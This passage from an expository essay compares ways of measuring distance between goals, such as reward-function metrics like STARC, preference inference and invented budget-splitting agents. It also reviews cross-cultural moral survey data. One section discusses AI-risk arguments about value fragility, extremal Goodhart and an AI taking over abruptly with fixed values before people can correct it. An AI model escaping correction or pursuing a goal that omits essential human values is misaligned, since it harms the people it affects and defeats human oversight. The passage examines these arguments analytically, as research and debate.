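EPIC averages over steps that may be impossible, such as jumping from one end of a maze to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on such steps, because its training data didn't include them. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, that takes account of how the environment works. But according to Skalse and colleagues, impossible steps can still influence DARD, and nobody has proved that it limits regret.

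Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, has three steps:

1. Replace each reward function R with a standard version c(R). This removes potential shaping, and it also ignores how an action's reward varies with the result, as long as the average is the same. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails becomes equivalent to 5 for either.
2. Divide c(R) by a measure of its size, so that scale no longer matters.
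3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as a straight line.

One way to carry out the first step is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the total reward that an agent following the fixed policy can expect from situation s onwards, and S′ is a random result of the action. The outcome is how much better or worse the action is than carrying on with the fixed policy.

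A STARC distance of zero means that two agents rank all policies in the same order. For other distances, let J₁(π) be the total reward the first agent expects from policy π, and let the range be the gap between its best and worst policies. Suppose the second agent replaces policy π₁ with another, π₂, that it likes at least as much. Then the first agent's loss obeys

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d

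where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. There is also always some replacement that costs the first agent at least L × range × d, for another constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with these two properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. However, U and L depend on the environment and the version of STARC, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10%.

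EPIC has neither guarantee if one measures regret against the range. Its limit on regret grows with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. In a test on 49,152 pairs of goals in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

STARC is harder to estimate in large environments. When Skalse and colleagues compared a goal for a robot arm with a shaped version of the same goal, they got a distance of about 0.90 instead of the correct 0. They got 1.71 for the opposite goal, so the estimates were in the right order even though the values were wrong. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses a related problem, comparing goals when the researcher has data on only a few of the possible steps.

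*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts STARC distances on a scale from 0 to 1, where a distance near 0 means that two goals rank policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means that they rank them in nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of goals are about 0.5 apart, so two goals picked at random will usually look unrelated rather than opposed.

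The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like these when the data include the true rewards. No such data exist for people, so a researcher who wants to measure the distance between two people's terminal goals has to infer the goals first, usually from what the people do.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from their behavior without further assumptions. It describes a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer can see only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy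 whatever the rewards are.

At least four explanations fit Singer's refusal to buy pork:

- He wants less suffering and plans well.
- He wants more suffering, but always chooses the action that serves his goal worst.
- He wants nothing at all and refuses pork by reflex.
- He wants only to perform the exact acts that he performs, and refusing pork is one of them.

Watching him in more situations wouldn't help, since one can extend all four explanations to predict the same behaviour in all of them. This is a deeper problem than the one with the three options, where making A unavailable would show whether the program preferred B or C.

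Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. The reflex and the wish to do exactly what one does take hardly more words to describe than the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest explanations. The account in which Singer wants suffering is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, which varies with the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their claims semi-formal and defend them for "reasonable" languages.

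In practice, almost everyone would accept the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people judge each other's rationality using assumptions they share but can't derive from observation alone. A researcher can also use such assumptions but should state them, because two researchers with different assumptions could infer different goals from the same behaviour.

Assuming that people are roughly rational still leaves some uncertainty about their goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that several goals usually fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows how the person plans. Most methods also assume that people make occasional random errors, but real people make systematic ones. For example, they tend to discount the future in a way that the usual models don't capture. Skalse and Abate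 cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred goals, and a better model reduced them.

Action distance avoids these problems because it doesn't require inferring a goal. Someone who only wants to predict what Singer will buy can ignore the four explanations. But they matter to anyone who wants to help him get what he wants, because a helper who believed the second one would bring him pork.

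### Two goods and a nearly equal split

If we stipulate people's goals, we can see how differences in those goals relate to differences in action. Hana and Ivo, two invented people, care only about hospitals and schools. Hana gives hospitals a weight of 0.51 and schools 0.49, and Ivo does the reverse. Each has £100 to spend.

Suppose first that every pound does as much good as the one before. Hana values a budget at 0.51 × hospitals + 0.49 × schools, so she spends everything on hospitals, which she values at 51. Ivo spends everything on schools. Their action distance, measured by where each pound goes, is 1. But if Ivo decides, Hana still values the result at 49, only 3.9% less. She would be just as happy with a budget of £96.08 that she controlled herself.

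Now suppose that each extra pound does less good than the last, so that Hana values a budget at 0.51 × ln(hospitals) + 0.49 × ln(schools). She spends £51 on hospitals and £49 on schools, while Ivo spends £49 and £51. Their action distance falls to 0.02. If Ivo decides, it is as bad for Hana as losing 8 pence of the £100.

The weights are the same in both cases, so the action distance doesn't show how far apart the two goals are. A distance of 1 also doesn't show that much is at stake. If Hana's weights were 0.9 and 0.1 and Ivo's were 0.1 and 0.9, they would also disagree about every pound when returns are constant, but Hana would lose 89%.

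STARC doesn't give a single answer for how far apart their goals are either. If the only options are to spend everything on hospitals or everything on schools, Hana values them at 0.51 and 0.49, and Ivo values them at 0.49 and 0.51. Subtracting the average leaves 0.01 and −0.01 for Hana, and −0.01 and 0.01 for Ivo. These are exact opposites, so the STARC distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ivo chose, Hana would also get her worst option instead of her best, although she values them only 0.02 apart. If they could also waste the money, which both value at 0, the distance would fall to about 0.035. The distance between goals therefore depends on the available options, just as an agreement rate depends on the situations.

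### Ten goods and one omission

Kim's goal includes ten goods, such as health, friendship and freedom. She needs all of them, so she values a budget by multiplying the amounts spent on each. With £100, she spends £10 on each good. Leo's goal is the same except that it leaves out the tenth good. With the same budget, he spends about £11.11 on each of the other nine and nothing on the tenth.

Only a tenth of the money goes to different places, so their action distance is 0.1, far less than the distance of 1 between Hana and Ivo. But if Leo controls the whole budget, one of the numbers Kim multiplies is zero, so by her standard the result is worth nothing.

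| Case | Action distance | What the first agent loses if the other decides, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two goods, constant returns | 1 | 3.9% |
| Two goods, diminishing returns | 0.02 | 0.08% |
| Ten goods, one omitted | 0.1 | 100% |

Leo would also lose much less if Kim decided for him than Kim would if Leo decided for her. The nine goods he cares about would get £10 each instead of £11.11, which for him is equivalent to a 10% smaller budget.

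Multiplying amounts ranks budgets in the same order as adding up their logarithms, so Kim's goal has the same form as Hana's with diminishing returns. The cases differ because Ivo still cares about both goods, while Leo gives the tenth good no weight. If Leo gave it a tenth of the weight he gives each of the others, he would spend about £1.10 on it, and Kim's loss would be equivalent to 13% of the budget. If Kim instead added up the ten amounts, she would lose nothing even when Leo ignored the tenth good.

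### Does power make small differences large?

According to a well-known argument, small differences in goals become enormous once an agent has great power over outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) and traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky claims that human value is *fragile*. He says the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail.

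Yudkowsky's examples each remove one thing that people value. Without boredom, an agent might replay a single perfect experience forever. Without contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that give them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, it might create flourishing that nobody feels. He also claims more generally that if one begins to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI creates from it falls rapidly.

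Carlsmith connects this claim to *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Two utility functions may be similar enough to be correlated over familiar outcomes. But an agent that searches a much larger space for the best outcome by one function may find something far outside the familiar range, where the correlation no longer holds. That outcome may be no better than a random one by the other function. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and thinks its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation fails.

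The invented cases suggest part of the answer, since a larger budget doesn't turn a small proportional loss into a large one in either of them. With constant returns, Ivo's best outcome is worth 96% of the maximum to Hana, whether he controls £100 or £100 trillion. More money makes her loss larger in pounds but not as a proportion. Kim loses everything if Leo controls the budget, even if it is only £100.

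Whether Kim controls any of the budget herself matters more for her. Suppose Leo first spends his part evenly on his nine goods, and Kim then spends hers.

| Kim's share of the budget | Kim's result, as a share of her maximum | Equivalent cut in the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 100% | None |
| 1% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 31% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

If Kim controls £10 of the £100, she can pay for the tenth good while Leo pays for the rest, and she loses nothing. Even £1 prevents most of the damage when measured by the equivalent cut in the budget. The two right-hand columns differ because multiplying ten amounts exaggerates changes, so that doubling the budget multiplies Kim's result by 1,024. This calculation assumes that Leo leaves her spending alone, since her share would protect nothing if he could take back her £1.

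Power can also do damage by creating new options. If the tenth good is clean air, Kim and Leo may live together for years without either having to give up anything for it. Leo's indifference to clean air matters only if he becomes able to use it up to produce more of the other nine goods. Skalse and colleagues mention a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), who proved that, under certain assumptions, pursuing a goal that omits some relevant features can be arbitrarily bad.

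Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when a goal omits something essential, the agent can sacrifice that thing to get others, and nobody else can restore it. The argument is much weaker when two goals differ only in how much weight they give the same things.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, raised similar doubts. She observed that the usual examples leave something out entirely, which is one particular way of being slightly wrong. A person describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, but a program that learned from many pictures would usually include them. She also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over abruptly and keep its first values forever. If people could keep correcting it, the result would depend on how quickly they did so compared with how quickly its influence grew.

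One reply to Grace is that a program can recognise ordinary faces and still fail at the extreme, rating an image of meaningless noise as the most face-like of all. Another is that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a distance. When returns are constant, Leo's goal is closer to Kim's by action distance than Ivo's is to Hana's, though Leo is by far the more dangerous substitute. These replies show that Grace's optimism about learned goals needs testing, but not that learned goals usually omit something essential.

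### Would one human's ideal future be worthless to another?

Carlsmith mainly asks why the argument should apply only to AI. Extremal Goodhart is not limited to non-human goals, and people's goals also differ. Some of his friends would be happy to see people live in machines that gave them perfect experiences, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future without value. If those friends still held that view after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's standard would seem to group them with a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

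He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. Both would give a patient a painkiller. But if they controlled the whole universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

This pair resembles Kim and Leo, because one goal omits something that the other includes. The losses are again unequal. A negative utilitarian might have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, since it contains no suffering, but a classical utilitarian would see an empty universe as an immense loss.

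Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who uses a railway map to illustrate his idea of the tails coming apart. Several lines share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes there. Beyond the shared section, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander thinks moral systems agree about stealing and charity because people developed them to fit the same everyday judgements.

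One way to resist the conclusion that people are paperclippers to one another is to argue that they might come to share the same values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that many people want good things mainly for themselves and their families. Two complete egoists would remain opposed however similar their personalities were.

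Another possibility is that selfish wants have limits. A person who already has enough for her family might spend the rest of a vast fortune on strangers. Carlsmith asks whether, if human wants can have such limits, one could design an AI whose wants do too.

A reader commenting on the essay objects that if other people's different goals were a threat to everyone, ordinary population growth would be bad for everybody already alive, since it dilutes each person's power. That seems wrong to the reader, because a larger population can leave an individual better off. This is a good objection to the idea that different goals are harmful in general, but it is weaker against the claim about a single all-powerful ruler, because people in a growing population can still trade, argue and stop one another.

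Carlsmith doesn't believe people are paperclippers to each other. He thinks a great many humans would produce a far better future than paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with absolute power. He points out that societies have never relied on everyone having the same utility function, and that they also use laws, incentives, and checks and balances, so nobody has to find out what a neighbour would do as a dictator. But he warns that having many powerful agents instead of one isn't enough if none of them cares about human welfare.

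### What ordinary agreement can predict

Suppose Kim and Leo each go through all 45 possible pairs of the ten goods and decide which good in each pair should get a small extra sum. Both choose whichever good is scarcer, except that Leo never chooses the tenth. They agree on the 36 pairs that don't include it. On the other nine, they disagree only when the tenth good is scarcer. If that happens half the time, their agreement rate is 90%.

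If the tenth good is never scarce in everyday life, Kim and Leo's agreement rate is 100%. Sampling more everyday choices would make a researcher more confident in that figure but would not reveal the difference between them. Their choices would be like the expert's direct route in the maze, which showed almost no difference between Mirage and the true goal.

A high agreement rate is good evidence about further choices of the same kind. If Kim and Leo have agreed on hundreds of ordinary spending decisions, they will probably agree on the next one. But their agreement is weak evidence about what either would do with the power to remove something everyone now takes for granted. A low agreement rate doesn't predict much about how someone would use power either, since Hana could hand her whole budget to Ivo and lose very little.

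To learn more about how people would use unfamiliar power, a researcher has to include situations that don't arise in ordinary life. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible steps and including few impossible ones. For Kim and Leo, this would mean asking what they would do if clean air became scarce or if they alone controlled all ten goods. The answers would be hypothetical, and people who have never held such power may not know what they would do with it.

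Regret is the better measure when one person is about to let another decide. Someone choosing a guardian for her children, or a trustee or AI system to manage her affairs, needs to know how bad the disagreements would be as well as how often they would occur. Agreement is more useful for predicting what people will do or whether they will clash. Hana's regret is tiny when returns are constant, but if she and Ivo shared one budget, they would still disagree about where to spend every pound.

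A researcher can estimate regret without first inferring anyone's whole goal. For example, the researcher could show Hana the budget Ivo would choose and ask how much of the £100 she would give up to make the decision herself. Her answer should be about £4, while Kim would give up almost everything to stop Leo. The researcher should ask both members of each pair because their answers can differ. Leo would pay only £10 to avoid Kim's choice. People may exaggerate if they don't actually have to pay, and someone who believes in absolute rights, as Regan might, could refuse to name a price.

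## Judging whether humans form a tight cluster

A researcher can measure the moral distance between two people without considering anyone else, but calling all humans morally close requires a comparison with outsiders who are further away. Suppose two random people choose differently 30% of the time. Humans then form a tight cluster compared with outsiders who differ from them 60% of the time, but not if the outsiders differ from them only 20% of the time.

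### Close compared with whom?

The easiest outsiders to study are agents that choose at random. Such an agent will differ from any person half the time when there are two options and three quarters of the time when there are four. Compared with these agents, people look close to one another if they agree clearly more often than chance.

Other human groups are a harder standard of comparison. The people of one country may be closer to each other than to people elsewhere. Comparing them can show whether humanity divides into distinct groups, but not whether humans as a whole are close to each other, because the outsiders are human too.

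To use another species as the outsiders, researchers would need situations that both species face. A chimpanzee can share food or keep it, but it can't report a colleague or return a wallet. An agreement rate between humans and chimpanzees would cover few of the choices people care about. It would also depend on whether researchers count a chimpanzee's gift of fruit and a person's gift of money as the same action.

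Language models are a convenient non-human comparison group because they can answer the same questions as people. But they learned from human writing, and the better a model imitates people, the less tightly clustered people will look in comparison.

The widest comparison class contains every mind anyone can imagine. Over 100 two-option situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10³⁰. A policy picked at random will differ from any given person's in 40 to 60 situations about 96% of the time. If humans differ from each other in only 30 situations, they are a tight cluster among these policies. But most of the policies follow no recognisable rule, and would save one drowning child and ignore the next for no reason. An average over them is little use to someone worried about an agent with a coherent alien goal, such as the paperclipper. If we give some minds more weight than others,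 the result depends on the weights, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

### An outsider in the middle

The simplest test compares the average distance between two members of a group with the average distance from a member to an outsider. The group is tight if the first distance is much smaller. This test can go wrong when the outsider behaves like the group's majority.

Suppose a share p of people take the more popular of two options. Two random people differ if the first takes the popular option and the second doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. They therefore differ with probability

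2p(1 − p)

Now take an agent that always chooses the popular option. It differs from a random person only when that person chooses the unpopular one, which has probability

1 − p

| Share taking the popular option | Two random people differ | A person and the majority-follower differ | A person and a coin tosser differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% | 50% |

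If a share p of people choose the majority answer to a two-answer question, two random people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the majority-follower disagrees with a random person with probability 1 − p. The first probability is larger whenever p is more than half, unless everyone agrees. The majority-follower is therefore closer to people than they are to each other, because either of two people may depart from the majority view and the majority-follower never does. The result also holds over many situations, because the overall distances are averages.

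With p at 80%, people form a tight cluster compared with coin tossers and a loose one compared with the majority-follower, even though their choices are the same in both comparisons. If an AI system agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, that alone wouldn't show that it chooses as a person does or that human morality is unusually diverse.

A researcher can detect a majority-follower by counting how often it takes the popular option. Over 100 unrelated situations where p is 80%, a person would take the popular option about 80 times and hardly ever more than 90. An agent that took it all 100 times would be an outlier, even though it is close to everyone. The language models in *Knowing But Not Doing* were similarly consistent in picking their favourite values.

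The correction for noise that Castro and colleagues described for single agents also works for groups. The researcher subtracts half of each group's internal disagreement from the distance between the groups. This gives 0.20 − 0.16 − 0 = 0.04 for the majority-follower, 0.50 − 0.16 − 0.25 = 0.09 for coin tossers, and 0.32 − 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 for a second human population with the same p. The corrected distance shows that the majority-follower differs from people, but it can't show how much people agree with each other, because it removes their internal disagreement.

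### Variation between groups

A second test asks how much of the total disagreement among people comes from differences between groups. Population geneticists use the *fixation index* to answer the same question about gene variants. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, applied it to survey answers and called the result the cultural fixation index:

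F = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the probability that two people from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the probability that two people from the same group do. Suppose 80% of one country and 40% of another say yes to a question, and the countries are the same size. Two people from the first country differ 32% of the time and two from the second differ 48% of the time, so H_g is the average, 40%. In the combined population 60% say yes, so H_T is 48%. F is (0.48 - 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if the same share of each country said yes, and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no.

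Muthukrishna and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, which contain about 85% of the world's population. The answers covered beliefs and reported behaviour as well as values. The next table shows three of their results and what each would mean for a single question that split the two countries' combined population evenly.

| Countries | Index | Two compatriots agree | One person from each country agree |
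|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 51% | 49% |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 63% | 37% |

An index of 0.15 therefore corresponds to a gap of 15 percentage points in agreement. The gap might really be half as large, because the paper also gives a formula for categorical answers that would double the index for two groups of equal size. (That formula could reach 2, although the stated maximum is 1.)

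Every country was less than 0.3 from both the United States and China. Muthukrishna and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier evidence that cultures are more alike than different, though they add that small differences can matter. But a low index means only that knowing someone's country doesn't help much in predicting their answers, not that people agree. If half of every country said yes to every question, the index would be 0 everywhere, yet two people chosen at random would agree only half the time.

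The index also breaks the triangle inequality. The United States is 0.115 from Sweden and 0.102 from Colombia, which adds up to 0.217, but Sweden and Colombia are 0.261 apart. So we can't infer how spread out humanity is from each country's distance to a single reference point.

Differences within countries can also be large. The average index between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. On average, two regions of India were further apart than the United States and Italy (0.061).

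### Checking for several clusters

The index works only if the researcher already knows which groups to compare. In the earlier example, 95% of one party would report a colleague and 95% of the other would keep quiet, so the index between the parties is 0.81. If the researcher divided the same population by eye colour, the index would probably be close to 0, and the researcher would miss the disagreement between the parties.

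Clustering methods look for groups without being told what they are. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used one on 130 countries. They had asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and measured nine preferences per country, such as sparing the young over the old. Their method starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It produced three clusters:

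- a Western one, containing North America and many European countries
- an Eastern one, containing countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, containing Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

A method like this will divide any data into three clusters if set to produce three, even if the countries are evenly spread. The researchers also standardised the nine preferences before clustering, so a preference on which countries hardly differed could count as much as one on which they differed greatly. The clusters therefore show which countries resemble each other, but not whether the differences are large.

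Some evidence suggests that the clusters are more than an accident of the method. They broadly match an existing cultural map based on other data, and the same clusters appeared among people who used only the pictures, not the written descriptions. Spain fell in the Western cluster next to Portugal, away from Spanish-speaking Latin America, so a shared language doesn't explain the pattern. But these are clusters of national averages. To find clusters of people, researchers would have to compare individuals' choices and check whether the same groups appeared in a second sample.

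### Testing for one shared answer key

*Cultural consensus theory* is a way to test whether everyone's answers could come from one shared set of beliefs. The anthropologists Romney and Weller and the psychologist Batchelder introduced it in 1986 so researchers could learn what a community believes without knowing the answers beforehand. In its basic form, each question has one answer the culture treats as correct. Person i knows it with probability D_i, which the theory calls competence, and otherwise guesses.

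With two options, two people match for certain if both know the answer, and half the time if at least one guesses. Their agreement rate is therefore

m = (1 + D_i × D_j) / 2

and 2m − 1 equals the product of their competences.

Suppose the first person agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 70%, while the second and third agree 65%. The products of their competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and the only positive competences that fit are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. A fourth person lets us test the theory. If she agrees with the first person 66% of the time, her competence is 0.4, and she should agree with the second person 62% of the time and with the third 60%. If she agrees with them much less often, the four people probably don't all share one answer key.

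With many people, researchers use factor analysis to look for a few patterns that could explain all the agreement rates. By a common rule of thumb, the data fit a single answer key if the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and nobody has a negative competence, which would mean giving the culture's "wrong" answer more often than a guesser would.

This rule can miss a serious division. Suppose two equal parties each have their own answer key, everyone follows their party's key equally closely, and the keys conflict on a share q of the questions. The first factor is then (1 − q)/q times as large as the second. If the keys conflict on a fifth of the questions, the ratio is 4 and the data pass as a single culture. The data fail only when the keys conflict on more than a quarter of them. The result therefore depends on how many contested cases the questionnaire includes.

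The word "competence" is also misleading in ethics, because the score measures how closely a person's answers match the shared ones, not whether the shared answers are right. A person who deliberately rejects the majority's view of animals would get a low score, just like someone who answered by tossing a coin.

### Choices and judgements across cultures

The Moral Machine collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, the user saw 13 crashes and chose between two possible outcomes for each. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

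Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In cases that set a young group against an old one, about 74.5% of choices therefore favoured the young, so two random users would differ at most 38% of the time. The 38% is a maximum because the cases also varied in other ways, such as whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and people agree more when some cases are clearer than others. A user who always spared the young would differ from a random user 25.5% of the time.

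An average of 74.5% could arise because about a quarter of users always spared the old, or because every user spared the old about a quarter of the time. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) distinguish between how stimuli change an average and how individuals respond to them, and argue that many psychologists want to describe most people. The Moral Machine was not built to measure agreement between individuals. It drew most of its cases from about 26 million possibilities, so two users seldom saw the same case.

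Nearly half a million users answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any average preference. Men and women, for example, leaned the same way on average, but two people within either group could still disagree often.

Countries differed more in the strength of their preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. A country's distance from the United States in these choices correlated 0.49 with its cultural distance according to the World Values Survey. The two measures therefore partly agree about which countries are close to the United States, but one can't reliably replace the other. Awad and colleagues also warn that their participants chose to take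 part and may not represent their countries. People who enjoy a website about driverless cars may resemble each other more than their compatriots do.

The same website also offered three trolley cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the choices of 70,000 people who said what a man should do in each case. The table shows the average of the countries' results and how often two people would choose differently in a country with exactly those shares.

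| Case | Would sacrifice one to save five | Two random people differ | A person and an agent who always sacrifices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley onto a side track | 81% | 31% | 19% |
| Turning it onto a loop, where a man's body stops it | 72% | 40% | 28% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 51% | 50% | 49% |

The cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, so comparing countries by that ranking would show perfect uniformity. But two people deciding what to do in the footbridge case would agree no more often than by chance. We can learn something about how people think from the shared ranking, but it doesn't make them likely to choose the same act.

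In the older study by Hauser and colleagues, two participants would have agreed about the footbridge 79% of the time, because few people accepted the sacrifice. The two studies asked different questions of different people, and about a third of the later study's participants were probably young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen in recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. So a moral cluster can look much looser in a new sample, even if the dilemma is the same.

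Many earlier studies may have exaggerated the difference between East and West because they compared the United States with China or Japan. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, while China and Japan were among the Asian countries least willing.

Some of the national variation may reflect social pressure. People were more willing to sacrifice in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries). Earlier research found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which would hurt anyone who can't easily replace their friends. Awad and colleagues suggest that this pressure may change what people believe as well as what they say.

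These online studies leave out people in small traditional societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. Each person heard four stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. The stories varied in whether the person acted on purpose or had a motive. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

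Overall, an intentional or motivated act had five times the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale. But intent had no significant overall effect in two of the societies, Yasawa and the Himba. Yasawa is in a part of the Pacific where norms against speculating about other people's reasons have been common. Intent made the largest difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, which would be culturally familiar to most readers of psychology papers. One of those readers and a person from Yasawa might both condemn a deliberate poisoning. A set containing only deliberate acts would show them agreeing and miss their disagreement about someone who poisoned a well by accident.

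Other findings point to shared morality. In a second set of stories about hitting someone, all ten societies excused people who hit in self-defence or to reach a bucket they needed to put out a fire. None excused an attacker for believing that hitting was morally praiseworthy.

The study's statistical model also separates differences between societies from differences between individuals. In the first set of stories, the variance was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals in the same society. In the second set, it was 0.37 between societies and 1.6 between individuals. Society accounted for about 57% of the combined variance in the first set but only 19% in the second, so whether the same 322 people form distinct groups or one varied population depends on the stories.

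The blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* argues that the study has many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. The study also had about 32 people per society and four stories per person in the first set, so the lack of a significant effect in one society is weak evidence that intent makes no difference there.

### Behaviour across cultures

There is much less evidence about what people in different countries do. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) compared how often people in various countries returned dropped wallets, with and without money in them. This is a better test of action than a trolley dilemma, because people actually have to decide whether to take the trouble to return a stranger's property.

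Muthukrishna and colleagues compared these return rates with survey distance in 33 countries. People tended to return fewer wallets in countries whose survey answers were further from those of the United States. The correlation was −0.53 for wallets without money and −0.49 for wallets with money. Distance from China had no clear relationship with return rates. Survey answers therefore partly predict honest behaviour, but a correlation of about −0.5 leaves roughly three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained.

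A correlation also doesn't show how much countries differ in behaviour. Return rates could correlate perfectly with survey distance whether they rose from 50% to 51% or from 10% to 90%. And each wallet records one person's choice once, so the data can't distinguish people who always return wallets from people who sometimes do.

Unpaid parking tickets are a more striking example of spread. Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats in New York, who were immune from penalties for not paying. Muthukrishna and colleagues report that the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat ranged from 0 for some countries to 249 for another. Immunity removed the fear of punishment, as the end of tax audits did for Sam, and revealed differences that the law would normally hide.

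Diplomats from different countries lived in the same city and faced the same lack of penalties, yet their conduct varied widely. Those from countries with stronger norms of corruption tended to have more unpaid tickets, so the differences were unlikely to be only about parking. Still, diplomats are an unusual group, and the highest national average may reflect a few people with bad habits. Some may also have had more reason to drive.

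### Survey values across cultures

Survey research generally finds that values vary more within countries than between them. Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock summarise two earlier results in *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that most people across European countries endorse core values such as freedom and equality. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) studied 66 countries and found that values differed more between individuals than between countries.

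Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock analysed survey data on the values of 40,185 people in 20 European countries and Israel. On average across Schwartz's ten values, country explained 8% of the variation among political moderates, 8% among people on the far right and 11% among people on the far left. For individual values, the share ranged from 2% for stimulation among moderates to 21% for power on the far left.

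Values varied more among people on the far left than among moderates on all ten measures, and they varied more among people on the far right than among moderates on nine. Calling oneself left-wing or right-wing therefore doesn't place a person in a tight cluster of values.

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) reports similarity directly, as the overlap between each pair of countries' score distributions. It covers 86,272 people from 60 countries and 22 variables, including values, trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap was 84%. For example, Yemenis trusted science half a standard deviation more than Americans did, but the two distributions still overlapped by 80%.

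A high overlap, like a low fixation index, shows only that two groups have a similar mixture of opinions. That mixture can still contain a deep disagreement, so 84% overlap does not mean 84% agreement.

Some pairs of countries also overlap much less than the average on particular issues. On personal and sexual matters such as abortion and homosexuality, the lowest overlap between two countries was 6%. People in Pakistan found such behaviour least justifiable, and people in the Netherlands and Sweden found it most justifiable. On violence against family members and similar acts, Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%, though the average person in both countries thought such violence was wrong.

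How researchers present a difference can change how large it seems. Hanel, Maio and Manstead showed 291 people graphs of two invented groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. When the overlap was 80%, the average rating was 78 for people who saw two overlapping curves, 65 for those who saw a bar chart of the averages and 57 for those who saw overlapping histograms. The curves produced the most accurate ratings if similarity means overlap, but someone who cares about averages, or about how often two people agree, might reasonably want a different number.

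### Do actions vary more than survey answers?

The evidence from different countries can't settle whether actions vary more than survey answers, because the studies used different people and different measures.

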